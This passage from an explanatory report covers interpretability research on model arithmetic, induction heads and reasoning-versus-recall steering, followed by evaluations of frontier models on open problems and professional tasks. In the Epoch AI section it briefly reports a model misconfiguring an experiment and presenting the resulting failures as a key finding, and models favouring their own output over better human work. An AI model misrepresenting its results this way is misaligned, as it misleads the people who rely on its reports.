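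Scores from the first weeks after release are therefore the best evidence about unfamiliar tasks, but they are also the most likely to be affected by faults in the test. OpenAI published its analysis of the memory settings four months after ARC-AGI-3 came out. By the time ARC Prize reported scores from an adapted setup, the public games had been available to developers for almost half a year.

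## What is found inside the network

A model can produce the same right answer through a general procedure or a convenient association. Researchers can sometimes tell which one it used by studying the computation itself, at least for open models, where they can read and change every number in the network as it runs.

The network represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, each of which adds something to the values. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and neurons then respond to patterns in the result. An active neuron can raise or lower the scores of particular output tokens. One can also treat the list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where a direction might run from the average point for French text to the average point for English text.

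A neuron that is active during subtraction may still contribute nothing to the answer. To test whether a neuron or attention head contributes, researchers switch it off, or replace its activation with the value it had on another prompt, and see whether the output changes.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used such interventions on four models that had to answer prompts like "226 − 68 =" without written steps. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs 20. Neurons at that position build up the answer, starting at about the middle layer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

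Each of these neurons follows a narrow rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to a particular digit in the result, to an even first number, or to two equal numbers. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules. The next table shows how three rules could combine on 226 − 68 = 158. The range rule comes from a real neuron, but the other two rules and all the scores are invented.

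| Rule | Score for 148 | Score for 158 | Score for 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The result ends in 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 4 |

A model gives each token a probability proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is its total score. If these were the only three candidates, 158 would get 71% and 168 would get 26%. But if the tens-digit neuron failed to respond to this pair of numbers, 158 and 168 would tie, and a small contribution to the scores from an unrelated neuron could decide the answer.

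Real failures seem to be of this type. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones and found that the incorrect ones had a larger number of relevant neurons on average, but that the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts.

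Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorize sums nor follow an algorithm. The range rule above covers more than 4,000 subtractions of numbers up to 300, so it does not record any single one. Whether a collection of such rules counts as an algorithm seems partly a matter of definition. If one rule reliably placed the result within ten consecutive numbers and another gave its last digit, the two together would always identify the answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes work by Lindsey and colleagues that found a similar combination, with one pathway approximating the result and another producing its exact last digit.

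### Larger models, other formats and longer sums

The much larger Llama 3 70B works in a similar way. It got 99% of multiplications right, compared with 84% for the 8B model, so better rules of the same kind may be enough for a large improvement. (Its division was worse, at 73% against 92%.)

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the rules depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

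That figure is weak evidence that the transplant repairs the calculation, because a simple classifier can already read the answer from the activations in the layers studied. The transplant may instead supply a finished answer. The experiment does suggest that the same neurons can output the answer in every format. When a model fails only on the word problem, the fault may therefore lie earlier, for example in how it picks the numbers out of the text.

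Most of this evidence comes from models that store a number such as 226 as a single token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran its arithmetic experiments only on Llama because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

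Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B digit by digit as it added three ten-digit numbers. To write the leftmost digits first, the model has to anticipate what will carry over from the columns to the right. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right, the exact amount is

$$\Phi=\sum_{j\ge 1}\frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

and the carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds digit, $\Phi$ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

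The activations vary smoothly with $\Phi$, which suggests that the network estimates $\Phi$ as a continuous quantity and then rounds down to get the carry. A small error in the estimate doesn't change the carry when $\Phi$ is 1.51, but when $\Phi$ is 1.98 it can turn a carry of 1 into a carry of 2. The model's errors did cluster where $\Phi$ was near a whole number, and they were typically off by one. A classifier could often recover the correct digit from the activations even when the model wrote the wrong one, although this doesn't establish that the network was using that information.

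### How two layers copy a new pattern

Studies of the network's internals can also explain why a model succeeds on unfamiliar material. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, studied induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "fox plate river" and later "fox plate". Two layers can work together to predict "river":

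1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next one. The position of "river" now carries a record that "plate" came just before it.
2. At the second "plate", a head in a later layer gives most weight to positions whose record matches the current token. It finds "river" and copies it to the output.

Let $x$ be the vector for the current token and $y$ the vector in a position's record. The later head scores that position by $x^\top W y$, where $W$ is a product of weight matrices from both layers. In a small trained network, Song and colleagues found that $W$ was close to a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise, so that

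$$x^\top W y\approx\lambda\,x^\top y$$

This is generally largest when the two tokens are the same. The calculation doesn't depend on which token it is, so the mechanism works on sequences that never occurred in training.

The network had two layers with one attention head each, and it lacked the kind of neurons that do arithmetic in Llama. It trained on random sequences, each containing one repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens. The test sequences had repeated segments of 25 tokens and different token frequencies. After about 2,000 training steps, errors fell abruptly on both the training and test distributions, and the weights of the two layers aligned at the same time. A one-layer network learned only which tokens were common.

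Whether the network learned the rule again depended on the variety in the training data. When the repeated segments came from a pool of fewer than about 740, the network did not learn to copy within 20,000 steps, though it could memorize a small pool. Varied labels have a similar effect in fine-tuning, but here the researchers could also see that the memorizing network lacked the matching step.

### Removing induction heads from large models

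Song and colleagues tested whether pretrained models rely on the same mechanism. In several models, mostly with 7 to 11 billion parameters, they ranked the attention heads by how strongly each acted as an induction head on random repeated tokens. They then switched off the top 50 and tested the models. In one task, the model had to complete text such as "Anna and Matthew went to the station. Anna gave a basketball to". In another, it was given examples of objects labelled as a sport, a plant or an animal and had to supply the next label. Each task also had a version with arbitrary symbols in place of the names or labels.

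The intact models did reasonably well on the symbol versions. Removing the induction heads reduced accuracy on these versions much more than removing 50 random heads, but had little effect on the ordinary versions. Song and colleagues suggest that models use memorized facts for familiar prompts and combine them with induction heads for unfamiliar ones. This is plausible for the labels, since a model can recall that tennis is a sport, but it explains less about the names, because no memorized fact determines who gets Anna's basketball. Perhaps other heads specialize in names.

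They also tested math word problems with written reasoning. The symbol version used 12 templates from GSM8K, with new numbers and symbols replacing names and objects. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Model and problems | Intact | 100 induction heads off | 100 random heads off | 250 induction heads off | 250 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 59% | 21% | 52% | 1% | 50% |
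| Llama 2 70B, symbols | 87% | 53% | 80% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 89% | 92% | 90% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B, symbols | 96% | 95% | 97% | 51% | 94% |

These models have 5,120 heads. Removing 250 at random (about 5%) lowered scores by at most 11 points, while removing the top 250 induction heads lowered them by at least 38. Llama 3's scores fell by at most one point when only 100 induction heads were removed, perhaps because other heads could do the same job.

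In this experiment the familiar problems suffered about as much as the symbol versions, and Llama 2 lost a larger share of its accuracy on them. So induction heads aren't reserved for unfamiliar material. Written reasoning constantly reuses earlier results, and the researchers suggest that this is why it depends on copying. Some of the loss may also come from presentation, because the scorer accepted only answers in the format shown in the prompt's worked examples, which the model also had to copy. (The higher scores on symbols don't mean that symbols are easier. The researchers had chosen templates from questions that a smaller Llama 2 model already solved.)

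### A direction between recall and reasoning

If a model can either recall an answer or work it out, its activations might reveal which it is doing. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a signal in versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They collected questions that need reasoning, such as GSM8K problems, and questions that need recall, such as those in PopQA, a set of factual questions. For questions from MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each required. The direction at a given layer is the difference between the average activations $h$ at the end of the question:

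$$r=\bar h_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar h_{\text{recall}}$$

The same direction separated the two groups across subjects, question formats and languages. In two of the models, a question's position along this direction had rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 with GPT-4o's rating.

Hong and colleagues then changed the activations to $h+\alpha r$ during a run. They used a positive $\alpha$ for reasoning questions and a negative one for recall, and tuned its size on separate questions.

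| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5% | 49.0 → 53.1% | 41.1 → 48.3% | 33.4 → 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7% | 61.9 → 63.5% | 37.5 → 50.1% | 29.2 → 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7% | 35.1 → 36.2% | 37.8 → 43.6% | 30.1 → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5% | 11.5 → 12.3% | 19.4 → 25.0% | 19.2 → 20.1% |

The effects are mostly small outside MMLU-Pro, the dataset on which GPT-4o's ratings defined the two groups. The table compares steered models with unsteered ones, so it can't show whether steering in another direction would also have helped.

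Steering the models away from reasoning lowered their accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on the original problems. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly memorized GSM8K. But the GSM-Symbolic variants also use larger numbers, so the difference might arise because harder arithmetic is more sensitive to interference.

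In another test, the researchers chose 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and for which its activations lay on the unexpected side. One question was about the speed of a sound wave after its frequency is multiplied by four. The model calculated that the speed falls to a quarter. When steered towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't change. Steering raised accuracy on the 184 questions from 0% to 21%. Since the researchers chose only questions the model had failed, almost any change to its answers could have produced some improvement.

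### Whether the direction stays fixed

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether a direction found once remains valid after further training. The study used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 200 reasoning questions and 200 factual ones of roughly similar length. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, as did a classifier using all 1,024 dimensions. However, a classifier that saw only the words in the questions reached 96%. The direction may therefore largely distinguish mathematical vocabulary from trivia, in which case it would still classify a memorized word problem as reasoning.

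Nabi then recomputed the direction in a version of the model that someone else had trained further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The new direction separated the questions just as well but differed from the original. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 in one layer. Even within the original model, two ways of computing the direction gave results with an average cosine of only 0.85, so some of the difference arises because many directions can separate these questions.

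The result is a reason for caution about methods that extract a direction before training and keep using it afterward. It doesn't show that the old direction had stopped working, because Nabi evaluated each direction only on the model it came from. Nabi also made no interventions and studied only one model and one round of further training.

### Using internal evidence to judge a new domain

Researchers can use internal evidence to choose test cases. For example, the account of carrying in Qwen3-4B predicts that sums with $\Phi$ just below or above a whole number will cause the most errors. A tester could write hundreds of such sums, whereas a random test set would contain few. Interventions can also rule out explanations that fit the scores equally well. The induction-head experiments show that particular heads contribute to success on symbols, which accuracy alone could not establish.

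Certifying that a model will succeed in a new domain is much harder. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. both identified the important neurons using only calculations that the model got right. A mechanism that explains those successes may be overridden, or never become active, on other inputs. Having a useful mechanism also doesn't guarantee the right answer. Llama 2 70B depended heavily on its induction heads for GSM8K, yet it failed 41% of the problems with all of them intact.

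The practical obstacles are also large. *Beyond the Black Box* notes that models now have up to trillions of parameters, and that there are too many possible texts to analyse fully. Most of these experiments examine a single output token or a short answer, while a frontier model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. To certify such a model for a new domain, researchers would have to know which mechanisms operate on every kind of input in that domain and how reliably they work together. At present, they can check that only by running the model on examples from the domain.

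## Frontier models in research and professional work

Open research problems are the clearest test of whether a model can produce a novel answer, because a solution that nobody has found can't be in the training data. AI models solved several famous ones in 2026. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

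One case has an unusually clear record of what the model did. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of $n$ points. Textbook methods take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps, respectively, and decades of work had improved them only by factors too small to change the exponents. Computer scientists therefore hypothesized that no method could lower either exponent, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

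*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with algorithms that take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps, respectively. The algorithms have no practical use yet. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent saves less than 2% of the steps in 3SUM, and the new method has enormous fixed overhead.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal version of the company's model Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed the central algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input.

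Earlier researchers had shown how to reduce both problems to a simpler one. It involves two groups of $N$ people each, a much smaller number $D$ of clubs, and a list of about $N^2/\sqrt D$ pairs with one person from each group. The task is to count the clubs that each listed pair shares. Checking the pairs one by one takes about $N^2\sqrt D$ steps, while fast matrix multiplication computes the table for all possible pairs in slightly more than $N^2$ steps. The new algorithm starts from a matrix multiplication method that Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits the work into a branching tree of small multiplications, and skips every branch that no listed pair needs. Many pairs share the same branches, so the total falls to about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps, less than the number of entries in the full table.

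Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm, replaced the model's link to the original problems with known links, and worked out further consequences. They also added a version that answers questions about single pairs as they arrive. An Anthropic model then verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

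The result rules out the claim that language models can only return stored answers. A tendency to repeat common text would have hindered the model, because most of the relevant literature treated the hypotheses as true. But the model succeeded by using existing ideas. Coppersmith's method relies on an identity from 1981, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities before abandoning them.

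### What solved problems leave open

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work, because developers train models heavily on mathematics and proofs are easier to check than to find. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. It has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, and a proof checker can identify the successful attempt. Without a checker, a user who takes the first answer has a 1% chance of getting a good one.

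Solved problems are also a selected sample. The Anthropic employee was investigating several open problems, and the paper doesn't report how many the model failed to solve.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this selection by fixing the questions in advance. Its June round had ten research-level problems from a wide range of fields (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Paid experts graded the answers and accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Depending on how borderline proofs are counted, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems, and the best entrant, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. The best entrant used the same model at its core but could also consult Claude and Gemini when it was stuck. All four entrants together also solved only six or seven, so the others seem to have solved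 few or no problems that the best one missed.

The systems were good at finding obscure references and at applying known techniques with great persistence. One solution used a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. The systems also produced a lot of worthless output, which people had to sort through. These models are now several releases old, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

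### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most professional work cannot be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard for Epoch's staff on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although it had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and had the best score on the short prompts of Humanity's First Exam. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

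*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an October round with earlier models, explains the method. That round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against the requirements an employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

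A model can therefore have a fairly high average and still fail every task. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. Epoch also dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that models can already do makes a result of zero more likely.

Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

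The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is consistent with one developer having trained more narrowly for benchmarks. But models with similar scores on a combined index can also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found such a difference between the previous versions of the two models, with Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. The ranking also depends on the tasks chosen. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law and chip design.

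Low scores on professional work are also rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges consider an AI's work on a freelance project at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score has risen from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5.

### How often models and people invent something

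It is hard to judge whether reusing existing ideas is a weakness of models without knowing how often people do the same. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with 24 human experts on eight unpublished machine learning tasks. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run gets up to 40 hours of computation on one processor, and the experts worked under the same limits. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

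Jaffe and Sherburn then had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort the submissions by novelty. The examples in the table are invented.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of human submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | Trying ten learning rates | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a new way, with each essentially unchanged | Using one paper's data filter with another's training schedule | 72% |
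| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published component | Rebuilding the filter to compare documents in pairs | 8% |
| Invented | Has at least one structural component that doesn't exist in the literature | Using a training signal that nobody has described | 0% |

None of 540 submissions from 18 models earned the label "Invented". None of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including failed and rejected ones, earned it either. No human submission earned the label, so the result doesn't show that models are less inventive than experts.

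It also doesn't show that they are equally inventive, because there were so few human submissions. The percentages are consistent with a total of 25. If the submissions are independent, finding no inventions among 25 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%, while finding none among 540 suggests a rate below about 0.6%.

The bar for "Invented" is also very high. The 3SUM algorithm overturned two central hypotheses of its field, yet it would probably count as "Modified" because it changes Coppersmith's method. Models have moved up the scale. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 submissions from any model was "Modified".

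Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique that worked as well as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computation. This is better evidence of a gap, but Owen and Bye tested only one technique, which they chose because it had worked. Most human researchers with the same budget might also have fallen short.

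### Forecasting scientific results

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) compares familiar and unfamiliar material more directly. The researchers turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions. Some asked whether a result would occur by a given date, and others asked which of four approaches would achieve it. Some results came out before a model's training data ended and others after, so the study also compares performance on the two groups. The scores below for the earlier results are calculated from the changes the researchers report.

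| Model and question | Results before the cutoff | Results after the cutoff | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, which approach | 83% | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, which approach | 76% | 70% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4, whether it will occur | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether it will occur | 50% | 53% | 50% |

The models scored four to six points lower at choosing an approach when the questions came from after their training cutoff, which is a small generalization gap if those questions were as hard as the earlier ones. They did no better than chance at predicting whether a result would occur. This wasn't an out-of-domain failure, because they did equally badly on results that were already public before the cutoff.

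The questions themselves may partly explain the wrong answers. One question was whether a method would show, by December 2025, that a particular type of opioid compound strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening certain side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, and its stated reason was that such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by then. That is reasonable for almost any finding described in such detail, but the researchers had based the question on a finding that did appear.

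### Other explanations for weak results at work

Wu and colleagues also let models search the web for material from before the cutoff, and the models' forecasts improved. Missing context therefore explains some of the weakness in forecasting, and it probably matters at Epoch too, where employees know things about their work that nobody has written down. But it can't explain every failure. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but didn't work out the standard they implied, and it produced a cluttered chart, while a designer given the same task made a clean one.

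Small errors can also add up over a long task, as in the Tower of Hanoi. But the session that produced the 3SUM algorithm was extremely long, and TasteVal runs could last up to 120 hours. In both cases the model could test its progress by checking a proof or looking at a score, so it had a chance to correct its errors. Length is probably a bigger problem when the model gets no sign that it has made a mistake.

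To test the effect of unclear standards, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the validation data on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data. Scores on that set-aside data often predicted the real score poorly.

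A drop of this size could mean that models have come to depend on the clear scores common in their training, or that the work is harder for anyone without a scoring rule. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the experts had the rule when they set the baseline.
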